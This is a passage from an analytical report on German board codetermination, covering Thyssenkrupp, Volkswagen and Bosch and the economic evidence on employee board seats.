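Unlike the 1976 Act, the 1951 Act also gives employees a veto over the labour director, the executive responsible for personnel. The board cannot appoint or dismiss the labour director if a majority of the employee side votes against it, so three votes are enough to block the decision on an 11-member board. Fulton notes that labour directors in these companies are often former union officials.

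### Two Acts in one group

Thyssenkrupp has both kinds of board. The parent company's board has a mediation committee under section 27 of the 1976 Act, and the Act gives its chair a second vote. The steel subsidiary's board has a neutral member, Frank-Jürgen Weise, whose appointment was announced in thyssenkrupp Steel's *Frank-Jürgen Weise is a new member of the Supervisory Board*. The 1976 Act doesn't provide for a neutral member, so the subsidiary almost certainly falls under the 1951 Act, as expected for a large steelmaker.

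Fulton describes coal and steel boards as having a neutral chair, but the chair and the neutral member can be different people. Henne chairs the subsidiary's board, and Knut Giesler, an IG Metall official, became her deputy in September 2024, according to thyssenkrupp Steel (2024). Henne also sits on the parent's management board, so the owner still supplies the chair. If the two sides split, Weise, the neutral member, can cast the deciding vote.

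| Decision that divides the two sides | Parent (1976 Act) | Steel subsidiary (1951 Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | Chair's second vote decides | Neutral member decides |
| Most executive appointments | Chair's second vote decides, after mediation | Neutral member decides |
| Labour director | Chair's second vote decides, after mediation | Employee side can veto |
| Sale of the parent's shares in the steel unit | Chair's second vote decides | Decision belongs to the parent |

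The last row shows why the employees' stronger position in the steel company did not help them in 2024. The parent owned the shares, so its board decided whether to sell them. The employee members of that board could speak for the steelworkers, but they could not call on a neutral member for support.

Any buyer would, however, have acquired a stake in a company with these rules. Whether the 1951 Act applies depends on what a company produces, its legal form and its size, and a change of owner affects none of these. If Thyssenkrupp spins off the steel unit, the neutral member and the veto over the labour director should remain. Employees may also have less say over the spin-off itself. When Thyssenkrupp separated its naval shipbuilder, TKMS, in 2025, it needed the approval of a shareholders' meeting, where employees have no vote.

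Even the veto has limits, because refusing a candidate does not put another one in the job. In autumn 2024 the steel unit's finance chief also ran human resources until the company appointed a successor, according to bbr's *New management team*. There is no sign that employee members caused the vacancy, but it shows that a company can operate for a while without filling the post that employees have most influence over.

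### Comparing the tie-breakers

A united shareholder side is sure to win under the 1976 Act, but under the 1951 Act it has to persuade the neutral member or someone on the employee side. The employee side likewise needs the neutral member or someone on the shareholder side to pass a motion of its own.

This should alter the bargaining even if the neutral member rarely has to decide. Suppose Marlow were a steel company and both sides thought its neutral member had an even chance of supporting the factory closure. If talks failed, the shareholders would have a 50 percent chance of gaining €25 million, an average of €12.5 million. They would therefore pay up to €27.5 million for an agreement, compared with €15 million when their own chair breaks the tie.

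More generally, let G be the shareholders' gain from the closure, c the cost of forcing it through and p the probability that the tie-breaker supports it. If G is greater than c and the shareholders care only about the average outcome, the most they will pay for an agreement is G − p(G − c). This limit is c with a loyal chair (p = 1) and G with an employee veto (p = 0). With a neutral member, it lies between c and G, depending on how both sides expect that person to vote.

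Workers may also accept a defeat more readily from a neutral member their representatives helped choose than from a chair the shareholders elected. If so, overruling employees would do less damage, which would benefit shareholders too.

They would also give up a lot, because a neutral member can stop them from closing a loss-making plant. The neutral member will not bear the losses if keeping the plant open turns out to be a mistake, or lose a job if it closes. The 1951 Act requires this distance and excludes anyone who works for the company, whereas Anthropic lets its staff settle some disputes. Someone with nothing at stake may judge a dispute more fairly, but may also know less about the business and have less reason to learn about it.

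The casting vote makes it clearer who is responsible for a decision. When Russwurm broke the ties at Thyssenkrupp, employees knew that the shareholder side had decided, and shareholders who disliked the result could vote for different representatives. A neutral member would be harder for either group to hold to account.

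## Volkswagen and Bosch: when the shareholder side is not made up of ordinary investors

Thyssenkrupp's ten shareholder members voted together although no owner could force them to. Volkswagen, Europe's largest carmaker, does have a controlling owner. Yet on 9 July 2026 its supervisory board rejected management's restructuring plan by 12 votes to seven, according to More and Amann in *Volkswagen rescue plan blocked by powerful labour faction, sources say*. The employee side has only ten votes. The other two came from the shareholder side, from Lower Saxony, the German state where Volkswagen has its headquarters.

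At Bosch, an engineering group and car-parts supplier, a small partnership holds nearly all the votes but almost none of the capital.

### Who fills Volkswagen's shareholder seats

Porsche SE, the holding company of the Porsche and Piëch families, has about 53 percent of the votes at Volkswagen's shareholders' meeting, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has about 17 percent. The Next Web's *Volkswagen plans 50,000 more job cuts, taking the total to 100,000* (2026) notes that Lower Saxony has 20 percent of the votes but only 11.8 percent of the capital. These shares differ because much of Volkswagen's stock carries no votes.

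An owner with 53 percent could normally fill all ten shareholder seats. At Volkswagen it can fill only eight, because the company's articles let Lower Saxony appoint two members for as long as the state holds at least 15 percent of the ordinary shares (Volkswagen Group's *Annual Report 2024*). The list of members in Volkswagen Group's *Annual Report 2025* gives this picture for the end of that year:

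| Connection | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Porsche and Piëch families | 5 | Three family members, the head of Porsche SE and a lawyer who sits on Porsche SE's supervisory board |
| Qatar | 2 | A former minister and the head of the sovereign wealth fund |
| Lower Saxony | 2 | The state premier and the education minister |
| No listed tie to a large shareholder | 1 | Susanne Wiegand, an investor |

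The head of Porsche SE, Hans Dieter Pötsch, also chairs Volkswagen's board and has the second vote in a tie.

Lower Saxony earns dividends like any other shareholder, but its premier must also win elections in a state where Volkswagen is a very large employer. The Edge Singapore reports that the state's two board members usually side with the employee representatives. When they do, the vote is 12 to 8, and Pötsch has no tie to break.

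The board can be treated as three groups: ten employee members, two state members and eight members for the other owners. If each group votes together, any two can win an ordinary vote against the third. The state and the other owners together have ten votes, enough for a tie, which the chair then breaks in their favour. The state therefore has as much power over ordinary decisions with two seats as the other owners have with eight. On the Shapley-Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, each group has exactly one third of the power.

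### The Volkswagen Act

Germany passed the Volkswagen Act in 1960, when it turned the carmaker into a stock corporation and sold shares to the public. One clause requires two thirds of the supervisory board, or 14 of its 20 members, to approve building or moving a plant, so the ten shareholder representatives cannot do either without votes from the employee side.

| Groups voting together | Votes | Ordinary decision | Building or moving a plant |
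|---|---|---|---|
| Employee side and Lower Saxony | 12 | Passes | Fails |
| Other owners and Lower Saxony | 10 | Passes with the chair's second vote | Fails |
| Employee side and other owners | 18 | Passes | Passes |

The employee side does not need the state's votes to stop Volkswagen from moving a plant abroad. But the other owners also have a veto, so the employee side and the state together cannot make the company build a factory at home. Lower Saxony's two votes make no difference to these decisions unless one of the other groups splits. For example, if Qatar's two members joined the state and the employee side, the three would have exactly the 14 votes they needed.

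The clause does not mention closures. Steitz and Waldersee acknowledge this in their explanation of the Act, but still conclude that the employee members can veto any far-reaching plan that affects factories. That seems too strong, because a closure needs only an ordinary majority, and the employee side can block one only if the state or another shareholder member helps. The employee side could perhaps argue that closing a plant and making its cars elsewhere amounts to moving it, but a court would have to accept that.

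Another clause requires more than four fifths of the vote at Volkswagen's shareholders' meeting for decisions that need three quarters elsewhere, so Lower Saxony can block them with its 20 percent. These decisions normally include changes to a company's articles, so the other shareholders can't delete the state's two board seats from Volkswagen's articles without its agreement.

The European Commission took Germany to the European Court of Justice over the Act, arguing that it discouraged investors from other countries. The original version also capped any one shareholder's votes at 20 percent and reserved board seats for the federal and state governments. In October 2007 the court ruled against Germany, which then dropped the cap and the reserved seats but kept the four-fifths rule. DW's *Germany in the Dock* describes the new version as an attempt to preserve the veto.

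The Commission sued again over the four-fifths rule, and the court dismissed that action on 22 October 2013, according to Volkswagen's *Disclosures Required Under Takeover Law*. The earlier judgment had objected to the rule in combination with the voting cap, which no longer existed. Neither case overturned the two-thirds vote on plants. Lower Saxony also kept its two seats, now under the company's articles instead of the statute.

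### The fall of Ferdinand Piëch

Ferdinand Piëch, a grandson of Porsche's founder, was Volkswagen's chief executive from 1993 to 2002 and then chaired its supervisory board. In April 2015 he told *Der Spiegel* that he was keeping his distance from Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time. Most people took this to mean that Piëch wanted Winterkorn removed.

The supervisory board's executive committee met on 16 April. Five of its six members reportedly backed Winterkorn: the three employee representatives, the state premier Stephan Weil, and Piëch's cousin Wolfgang Porsche. Piëch, the sixth member, resigned on 25 April without a vote of the full board.

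Piëch would probably have lost even with the whole family behind him, because the employee side and the state had 12 of the 20 votes on the full board, enough to keep a chief executive they supported. The episode shows that a chair's second vote is of little use to someone who cannot bring a decision to a tie. Because the family was divided, it is not an example of employees and the state defeating united owners.

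Berthold Huber, the board's vice-chair and a former head of the union IG Metall, led the supervisory board until October. For a few months, owners with more than half the votes had a trade unionist leading their supervisory board, though Huber did not inherit the chair's second vote.

### Plants and jobs since 2024

In September 2024, Volkswagen cancelled a long-standing job guarantee and said that it might close German plants. After strikes, the company and IG Metall agreed in December on up to 35,000 job cuts in Germany by 2030 (Steitz 2026). In return, Volkswagen agreed not to make compulsory redundancies during that period. About 20,000 employees of the core brand later agreed to leave voluntarily (RTTNews, *Volkswagen On Track With Restructuring Plan; Says 20K Workers Accept Early Exit*).

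The December agreement came out of collective bargaining, backed by strikes, so it is hard to say how much the board seats contributed. The events of 2026 are a better test because their outcome depended on board votes.

In June 2026 news leaked that the chief executive, Oliver Blume, was planning to double the job cuts, possibly close four German plants and move the passenger car and components businesses into separate legal entities. Wiegand resigned from the supervisory board that month, partly over concerns about Volkswagen's governance, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Reuters' *Volkswagen Supervisory Board Susanne Wiegand Unexpectedly Resigned*. Her departure left the board with 19 members, seven of them representing the other owners.

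All ten employee members and both state members voted against the plan on 9 July, Fung reported in *Volkswagen's plan to close four German factories rejected by board*, based on German press accounts. Wiegand's resignation had left a seat empty, temporarily giving the employee side a majority of ten votes to nine over the state and the other owners combined. Blume would therefore have lost even if he had won over Lower Saxony, because without a tie Pötsch would have had no second vote.

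Blume said a few days later that he sensed broad support on the board for his analysis and for the need to act (Volkswagen Group, 2026). The board may have agreed with his analysis, but 12 members had just rejected the proposed measures. In *Oliver Blume lets ultimatum run out* (2026), the Volkswagen Works Council accused him of ignoring its deadline for telling staff which sites and jobs were at risk.

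By late August, the employee side and Lower Saxony had each drawn up an alternative plan, according to More, Rinke and Amann in *Volkswagen CEO faces battle with rival stakeholders, angry workers*. Nobody has published either plan, but the fact that there were two suggests the allies did not want quite the same thing. A court appointed Marianne Heiß, a former board member, to Wiegand's seat (Volkswagen Group's *Marianne Heiß returns to the Supervisory Board*). This brought the board back to 20 members, and Lower Saxony could again decide the outcome by changing sides.

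Management then threatened to bypass the supervisory board. Amann and Steitz report in *Fear and compromise* that executives were ready to call an extraordinary shareholders' meeting to approve the cuts if the board refused again. It is uncertain whether they would have won. Porsche SE and Qatar have about 70 percent of all votes. If only they and Lower Saxony voted, Porsche SE and Qatar would have about 78 percent of the votes cast. That is enough under the usual three-quarters rule for overriding a supervisory board, but not under a four-fifths rule. People involved in the talks feared a legal dispute lasting years.

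Blume, Pötsch and the state premier, Olaf Lies, worked out the outline of a compromise on 2 September. Management would get its job cuts but postpone the separate legal entities, which would have reduced Lower Saxony's influence. The employee representatives then joined the talks. If the state had already settled, they could no longer count on winning a vote, because the state and the other owners could force a tie, which Pötsch would break. That would have given the employee representatives a strong reason to negotiate, in addition to the threat of a shareholders' meeting.

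The supervisory board unanimously approved the revised plan on 3 September. It provides for about 50,000 job cuts worldwide, in addition to 50,000 already under way (Amann, Steitz and Dey, *Volkswagen flags 50,000 job cuts across group as board approves turnaround plan*). Production at the plants in Emden, Zwickau, Hanover and Neckarsulm is secured only until dates between 2031 and 2034, but the board did not order them to close. Management is looking for other uses for them and has until the end of June 2027 to present a plan for Volkswagen's European factories (Volkswagen Group, *Supervisory Board approves Future Plan 2030*).

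The board also agreed to limit the decisions that need its consent to those of major importance for the whole group. This may turn out to be the other owners' most lasting gain, because the employee side and Lower Saxony can use their majority on the board only for decisions that come before it.

The Next Web remarks that the workforce and a German state approved their own job cuts. They did so only after defeating a harsher version, and under a threat to bypass them. The cuts still require negotiations with unions, and strikes remain possible. The employee side and the state gained time and kept the corporate structure that gives them influence, but they did not stop the company from shrinking.

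The July vote shows that a third group can take control of a board away from owners who hold most of the votes, and the events of September show the limits of that control. Lower Saxony set its own conditions for changing sides, including protection of its own power.

### The diesel fraud

Employee representatives might make a board better at catching dangerous or illegal products. Staff often know about a problem before outside directors do, and a representative whom the company cannot easily punish should be able to raise it. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the obvious test case.

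In September 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had it. The company set aside €16.2 billion for damages and penalties, and went from an operating profit of €12.7 billion in 2014 to a loss of €4.1 billion in 2015, according to Board Agenda (2016).

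The supervisory board had not uncovered the fraud, although employees held half its seats and Huber, a trade unionist, was leading the board when the news broke. At the very least, employee representation did not prevent a large and long-running deception.

Critics go further and argue that they made oversight worse. On this view, employee representatives and Lower Saxony wanted jobs in Germany, managers wanted freedom to run the business, and each side gave the other what it wanted. Diesel cars supported many of those jobs, so nobody in the alliance had much reason to ask how the cars met American emissions limits so cheaply. The employee members defended Winterkorn against Piëch five months before the scandal forced Winterkorn to resign.

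Volkswagen's history makes this plausible. In 2007 a court convicted its former personnel chief, Peter Hartz, of breach of trust over illegal payments to the head of the works council, Klaus Volkert, who later went to prison. The payments were a far cruder bargain than trading votes for jobs, but they show that managers thought the goodwill of employee leaders was worth buying.

But the diesel case does not show whether Volkswagen would have behaved better with ten more directors elected by shareholders. The shareholder-elected directors it had did not find the fraud either. After the fraud came out, the shareholder side supplied a new chair, Pötsch, who had been Volkswagen's finance chief until that autumn. Nine years later, the shareholder side judged him independent of management, partly because so much time had passed.

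Companies without employee-elected directors have also committed similar frauds. Caterpillar, Cummins and other makers of truck engines settled US claims in 1998 that they had used devices to defeat emissions tests, and Fiat Chrysler's US subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2022 over its diesel vehicles. At Boeing, where shareholders elect every director, the board failed to deal with flaws in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

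These examples show that such failures can happen without employee seats, but not whether the seats make them more likely. Testing that would require comparing how often similar companies with and without the seats break the law. I would put more weight on why the expected benefit didn't appear. The seats went mostly to works council leaders and union officials, whose main job was to protect employment, rather than to the engineers who knew about the software. A seat gives staff a way to warn the board only if the people with the information trust the representative, and the representative is willing to use that information against a product that pays their wages.

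Bosch supplied engine control units for the cars, and in 2019 German prosecutors fined it €90 million for negligent supervision. Employees also hold half the seats on Bosch's supervisory board, but the owner represented by the other half has almost no financial interest in the company.

### Votes without capital at Bosch

Robert Bosch founded the company in 1886 and died in 1942. In 1964 his heirs sold most of their shares to what is now the Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation that funds work in areas such as health and education. The foundation transferred its voting rights to a separate body, now called Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand (roughly, "industrial trust").

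| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Stiftung (charitable foundation) | About 94 percent | None |
| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand (voting trust) | About 0.01 percent | About 93 percent |
| Bosch family | About 5 percent | About 7 percent |

The company owns the remaining shares. This resembles Marlow after Ines's gift to the hospital, except that a group of trustees has the votes instead of a founder.

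The voting trust is legally a partnership with around ten partners, who have included current and former Bosch managers, outside businesspeople and family members. The existing partners choose new ones, so neither the foundation nor the employees can replace them. Like the Bosch trust, Anthropic's trust votes without an economic stake.

Partners in the trust gain almost nothing personally when Bosch's profits rise, but they aren't necessarily independent of management. Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, who became chair of the supervisory board in 2022 and was also one of the trust's two managing partners, had been Bosch's finance chief. Trustees like him know the business well, but they may find it difficult to conclude that former colleagues are running it badly.

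Bosch is a limited liability company covered by the Act of 1976. With 93 percent of the votes, the trust can choose all ten shareholder members of the supervisory board, and no other shareholder has a position like Lower Saxony's at Volkswagen. The trust can also instruct the executives directly through the shareholders' meeting, which the owners of a German stock corporation generally cannot do.

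Employee seats and control by trustees have coexisted at Bosch for about half a century with little legal difficulty. Neither replaces the other, because the trust protects Bosch from takeovers and from investors who want higher dividends, while the seats give the workforce information and a voice on the board.

### What Bosch's employees obtained

Bosch's workforce still faces job cuts, even though the people who control the company don't share in its profits. In September 2025 Bosch announced about 13,000 job cuts in its car-parts business by the end of 2030, mostly in Germany, on top of about 9,000 already planned. It cited weak demand and high costs, much as an investor-owned supplier would have. Trustees who want a company to last for generations may be just as willing to close a loss-making line as investors who want a return next year.

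An earlier agreement with the employee side ruled out compulsory redundancies in Bosch's German car-parts business until the end of 2027. Bosch could still cut jobs there, but only through voluntary departures, early retirement and similar measures. German law also requires employers planning mass redundancies to negotiate compensation with the works council, whoever sits on the supervisory board.

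Bosch employees obtained different outcomes at different sites in 2026. At Bamberg, Bosch ruled out dismissals until the end of 2032 and kept the 32-hour week (Dobler, *Bosch sichert das Werk Bamberg bis 2032, die 32-Stunden-Woche bleibt*, 2026). At Nuremberg, it plans to cut 900 jobs, about half the workforce, by the end of 2029, and IG Metall warns that the plant may close after that (Evertiq, *Bosch to cut 900 jobs at Nuremberg plant*, 2026). Bosch also plans to cut about 750 jobs in a division at Abstatt (Schwarzwälder Bote, *Bosch plant Abbau bei Vehicle Motion*).

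Tens of thousands of Bosch's German employees are due to change employer. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Bosch-Chef* reports that the chief executive, Christian Fischer, promised to carry over their contracts unchanged. These employees will still count towards the parent's workforce and can still vote for its supervisory board if Bosch keeps control of the new employer, but they will lose that vote if Bosch sells the business, even if their contracts stay the same.

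None of these concessions can be confidently traced to the supervisory board. The Bamberg agreement, for example, covers matters that works councils and unions negotiate. Still, Bosch employees won guarantees from an owner with the votes to overrule them, just as employees elsewhere have won them from investors. The trust's lack of a financial stake may have made it more patient, but the job cuts provide no clear evidence of this.

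## What employee seats changed in German companies

Thyssenkrupp, Volkswagen and Bosch all cut jobs, but so did many companies without employees on their boards. Economists can't observe what Volkswagen would have done if shareholders had elected all 20 board members, so they compare groups of companies. This is difficult mainly because German law gives employees more seats in larger companies, which differ from smaller ones in pay, profits and much else regardless of who sits on the board.

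A 1994 reform largely solved this problem, but only for boards on which employees hold a third of the seats. The evidence on parity mostly comes from comparing larger companies with smaller ones and is less secure.

### The one-third rule and the reform of 1994

The one-third rule applies to companies with 501 to 2,000 employees. Under this rule, a board of nine has six shareholder members and three employee members, so a united shareholder side wins without needing a casting vote.

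Until 1994 the rule also covered stock corporations with 500 employees or fewer, unless one family owned them outright. The governing coalition of conservatives and liberals wanted to abolish the seats in all these small corporations so that the same rule would apply to them as to limited liability companies. The Social Democrats, who had a majority in the upper house of parliament, wanted to keep the seats. Under a last-minute compromise, existing corporations kept the seats permanently, while those incorporated since 10 August 1994 have them only if they have more than 500 employees.

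*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) uses this date to compare otherwise similar companies. Suppose Marlow, with its original 40 employees, became a stock corporation in July 1994, and a rival of the same size did so that September. Marlow's employees would elect a third of its board, while the rival's would elect nobody. One pair would prove little, because the rival might have better managers, but such differences should largely even out across many companies.

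The main comparison covers West German stock corporations incorporated up to two years before or after the cutoff. The economists linked company accounts to social security records through 2014. They also compared older and younger limited liability companies, whose rules did not change in 1994. If the older companies paid more in this group too, their age would explain the difference better than their boards.

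The reform changed who sat on boards. Among listed stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, employee representatives held 29 percent of the seats in the older group and about 3 percent in the younger one. Older corporations could not remove the seats by reincorporating. Jäger and colleagues found no sign that founders had delayed incorporation to avoid the rule, and the two groups had similar industry mixes and survival rates.

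### Pay, investment and profit

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that codetermination would deprive companies of capital. Their argument is a version of what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a company can spend €10 million on a machine that will bring in €12 million and has no resale value. Once it is running, the employees use their influence to claim a quarter of the €12 million in higher pay. The owners are left with €9 million, which is €1 million less than they spent. If they expect this, they won't buy the machine, and everyone misses out on the €2 million it would have created.

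If the prediction were right, companies with employee seats should have higher pay and less capital. Jäger and colleagues found neither.

| Outcome | Companies with one-third employee seats, compared with those without | Statistically distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Company's pay level, after adjusting for who works there | 0.4 to 2.3 percent higher | No |
| Employees' share of value added | About 3 percentage points lower in most comparisons | No |
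| Value added per worker | 2 to 8 percent higher | No |
| Fixed assets per worker | Roughly 56 to 80 percent higher | Yes, though only weakly in some comparisons |

The pay result is the most precise. The simpler comparisons rule out a pay increase of more than about 4 percent, and the least precise comparison rules out one of more than about 8 percent. The seats also did not narrow the pay gap between high and low earners within a company.

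The economists also tested whether employee seats gave workers a larger share of any extra income. Among companies without the seats, those whose workers produced 10 percent more value paid them about 0.7 percent more. The figure was almost the same in companies with the seats, so employee representatives do not seem to have strengthened workers' bargaining over pay.

The estimated increase in fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and patents, is surprisingly large but imprecise, and the data fit a much smaller increase nearly as well. They are strong evidence against the large fall in investment that the hold-up argument predicts. The effect on value added per worker is even less certain, because the data are compatible with a rise or a fall of well over 10 percent.

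The outsourcing results show how much such findings can depend on the sample. In the first version of their paper, from November 2019, Jäger and colleagues reported that companies with employee seats produced considerably more of their output in-house. Value added as a share of revenue was 16 percentage points higher than the 43 percent in companies without the seats. The August 2020 revision used a smaller set of companies that could be matched to social security records, and the effect was closer to zero. The evidence that employee seats reduce outsourcing is therefore weak, although employee representatives might understandably want less of it.

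Neither version found a clear effect on profitability. But most of the companies were not publicly traded, and the data did not include dividends. Even if reported profits were unchanged, owners might have received less cash because the companies spent more on plants.

A company's incorporation date did not always determine whether it had employee seats. A few younger companies had them because they had grown past 500 employees or belonged to a large corporate group with employee seats, and a few older ones were exempt because a family owned them. These exceptions make the older and younger companies more alike, so comparing them slightly understates any effect of the seats.

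The bigger limitation is that this evidence compares giving employees a third of the seats with giving them none, in mostly small companies. It does not show what happens when employees hold half the seats in a company the size of Bosch and the chair breaks ties. Employees with three of nine votes need two shareholder representatives to side with them to win, while employees with ten of 20 votes need only one.

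### Parity and the value of a company

The best-known estimate of parity's effect on company value is also the most negative. Gorton and Schmid (2004), in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm*, found that investors valued companies with parity 31 percent lower than companies where employees had a third of the seats.

Companies with parity also had more staff and more debt. Gorton and Schmid interpret the debt as a defence by shareholders, since employees cannot claim money that the company owes to its lenders.

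An earlier version, Gorton and Schmid's *Class Struggle inside the Firm* (2000), explains the method in detail and gives a discount of 26 percent. They studied the 250 largest listed companies outside finance from 1989 to 1993, which left 902 yearly observations after exclusions. They measured each company's stock market value divided by the book value of its equity. Before comparing the two kinds of board, they removed all the variation they could attribute to company size. They also controlled for industry and share ownership.

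This is a serious attempt to solve the problem of size, but it probably only partly succeeds. Parity depends on how many people a company employs in Germany. A supermarket chain needs far more staff than a software company with the same stock market value, so it is much more likely to have parity. If investors prefer businesses with few employees, the chain would look cheap for reasons unrelated to its board. Controlling for broad industries removes only part of this difference. The years studied are also unusual, because German reunification happened in the middle of them and opened up a supply of cheaper labour in the east.

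Fauver and Fuerst (2006) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Does good corporate governance include employee representation?*. They argue that employees bring first-hand knowledge of operations to the board and help it monitor managers. They found the largest potential benefits in companies whose work requires a lot of coordination, but the benefits did not appear to extend to union representatives.

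These findings conflict less than they seem to. When employee representation rises from a third of the seats to half, the Act of 1976 also reserves two or three seats for unions. A company might gain from having a few knowledgeable employees on its board but lose from giving the employee side more power. *Corporate Governance and Employee Power in the Boardroom* (Balsmeier, Bermig and colleagues, 2011) used game theory to measure employees' voting power and found that company value first rose and then fell as that power increased. *Worker Directors* (Addison and Schnabel, 2009) reviewed the evidence and likewise concluded that the best level of representation for shareholder value is probably below parity. Codetermination, however, is not mainly supposed to help shareholders.

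Results on productivity have been just as unstable. In 1993, Fitzroy and Kraft compared 68 companies in 1975 and 1983 and concluded that codetermination reduced productivity by almost 20 percent. In *Co-determination, efficiency, and productivity* (2004), they found that the move to parity in 1976 raised it. Since the same researchers reached opposite answers about the same law, a single estimate from this literature, including the 31 percent discount, deserves little confidence.

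### Job security in exchange for lower pay

In *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (2014), Kim, Maug and Schneider examined whether parity representation protects employees when their industry is in trouble.

A company can promise to keep its employees through a downturn if they accept somewhat lower pay in good years. The promise benefits both sides, since shareholders can spread their risks across many companies and employees usually depend on one. But it is hard to enforce, because once the downturn comes, shareholders have already benefited from the lower pay and would gain by laying people off anyway. Kim and colleagues suggest that seats on the board give employees a way to enforce the promise.

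The study covered 142 companies from Germany's two main stock indices between 1990 and 2008, using records for each of their sites. Employees held half the board seats in about two thirds of the yearly company observations, a third of the seats in a fifth of them, and no seats in the rest. An industry counted as in trouble if employment at companies outside the sample fell by at least 5 percent and did not recover the next year. This definition relies on layoffs that the boards under study did not control.

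In such periods, companies with parity kept about 8 percent more of their staff than other companies. Kim and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that parity protected employees completely. But the protection covered only office staff and skilled manual workers, not unskilled manual workers. The researchers found none of the unskilled workers among the employee representatives on the boards.

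Employees with vocational or university qualifications also earned about 3.3 percent less in companies with parity. Someone who would otherwise earn €50,000 was in effect paying €1,650 a year for greater job security. Profits and share values fell further in downturns at companies with parity, as one would expect if shareholders bore more of the risk. Over good and bad years together, shareholders in these companies did as well as those in companies without parity.

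This is hard to reconcile with a 31 percent discount, and the samples cover overlapping periods. Kim and colleagues cite a 2007 survey of 13 studies that also found no systematic link between parity and company performance, so the large discount looks like an outlier.

### Comparisons at 2,000 employees

A natural test of parity compares companies with just under 2,000 employees to companies with just over 2,000. A company with 1,950 employees should be much like one with 2,050, except that the larger one has to give employees half the seats instead of a third.

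Kim and colleagues compared companies just above and just below the 2,000-employee threshold. In troubled industries, employment held up better in the companies just above it, as their theory predicted. They also repeated the test with artificial thresholds at every multiple of 50 between 1,500 and 2,500, and found that the effect was strongest around the true threshold. If company size alone explained the result, we would not expect a peak there.

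Even so, this test is less secure than the comparison of companies by incorporation date, because a company's number of employees changes from year to year and is partly under its control, while its incorporation date is fixed. The test also covered few companies, since only about 6 percent of the yearly observations of sites fell in troubled periods, and fewer still belonged to companies near the 2,000-employee threshold. When the researchers halved the range around that threshold, the result was no longer statistically significant.

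Another weakness affects both this sample and the wider comparison. The researchers could match only companies that still existed between 2004 and 2006. If job protection had helped drive some companies out of business in the 1990s, those companies would be missing from the data, and parity would look safer than it was.

The estimate of 3.3 percent lower pay is also open to question. The main method compares each site with itself over time, so it relies largely on companies that gained or lost parity during the period. Those that lost it had mostly sold large parts of their business, which could have affected pay regardless of parity.

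### Finland, France and national economies

In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) summarise their study with Jarkko Harju, which compared companies above that threshold with smaller ones before and after the reform. Wages rose slightly in the companies the law covered, and productivity rose by more. Investment and survival also tended to improve.

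Under the Finnish rule, unlike the German one, the company and its workers negotiate what form representation will take. The result is usually an exchange of information that gives workers little formal power. The Finnish results are therefore better evidence about the effects of giving workers a voice than about the effects of giving them half the votes.

France extended employee board representation in large companies in 2015. According to Jäger and Schoefer, a 2025 study by Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke found results there similar to those in Germany and Finland. Relations between employers and unions are much more hostile in France than in Germany, so codetermination can apparently avoid doing damage even without German habits of cooperation.

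Studies of individual companies could still miss effects on the whole economy, because when one company improves its working conditions, its competitors may have to follow. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) therefore compared countries that introduced or extended codetermination with a weighted combination of countries that did not. It covered ten major reforms across 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019, and found no significant effect on wage growth, employees' share of national income, productivity growth or growth in output per person. With only ten reforms, the margin of error is wide. Governments also chose when to pass these laws, and other changes at the time may have affected the results.

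Much of the strongest recent evidence comes from the economists Jäger and Schoefer and their co-authors. Their methods are more convincing than those of older studies, but the findings would be more secure if independent researchers reached similar results by studying other reforms.

### Aims other than pay and profit

The major studies hardly address whether employee seats make a company's products safer or reduce the harm it does to others, though a company with a safety mission would find this more useful to know. Economists have good records of wages, jobs and assets, but no equally complete records of dangerous products that a board stopped in time.

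In the first version of *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger and colleagues found that the one-third rule raised the share of women on supervisory boards by 15 percentage points and reduced the share of members with titles of nobility by more than half. Employee seats thus brought in people shareholders had tended not to choose. It is unknown whether these people asked different questions about risk.

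There is also some evidence that codetermination slightly improves how employees rate their jobs. But in their 2026 overview, Jäger and Schoefer still list such subjective outcomes as open questions, along with innovation and financial performance.

The evidence on layoffs may be the closest thing to a test of whether board members will defend an interest that conflicts with short-term profit. They protected groups of workers that had elected one of their own, but unskilled workers in the same factories did not benefit. The diesel fraud at Volkswagen fits this pattern, since the employees whose jobs depended on the cars had ten representatives on the board while the people harmed by the emissions had none. This gives little reason to expect employee representatives to protect the public when doing so would put their colleagues' jobs at risk.

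### How companies avoid the seats

Since late 2004, a company has been able to become a European company (*Societas Europaea*, or SE), a legal form available throughout the European Union. Management negotiates employee participation in an SE with a body that represents the workforce. A German corporation that converts to an SE must keep its existing level of employee representation.

This can freeze employees' rights as well as protect them. Suppose Marlow has 1,900 employees, who elect a third of its supervisory board. If Marlow stays a stock corporation and hires another 200 people, its employees will be entitled to half the seats. If it first becomes an SE, it can keep the one-third board, because the Act of 1976 does not apply to SEs. Similarly, a limited liability company with 450 employees can become an SE before it reaches 500 and keep growing with no employee seats.

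Converting to a European Company (SE) once employees already hold board seats does not let a company avoid codetermination. Addison and Schnabel note that Porsche, BASF and Allianz kept equal numbers of shareholder and employee representatives when they became SEs, whereas some companies near the codetermination threshold set up SEs with no employees on the board. The SE form can therefore limit codetermination most in companies that are still growing.

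The number of companies with parity under the Act of 1976 peaked at 767 in 2002 and had fallen to 721 by 2006. Fulton counted 641 for the end of 2016, about 16 percent below the peak. Avoidance cannot explain all of the decline, since companies also merge, shrink and close, but Sick found that avoidance is growing, which suggests that it explains some of it.

Companies can also avoid codetermination by using a foreign legal form. In 2005 one in seven new private limited companies in Germany used a British form, to which German codetermination law does not apply. But most new companies are far too small for the law to affect them, so few of their founders can have chosen the British form to avoid codetermination.

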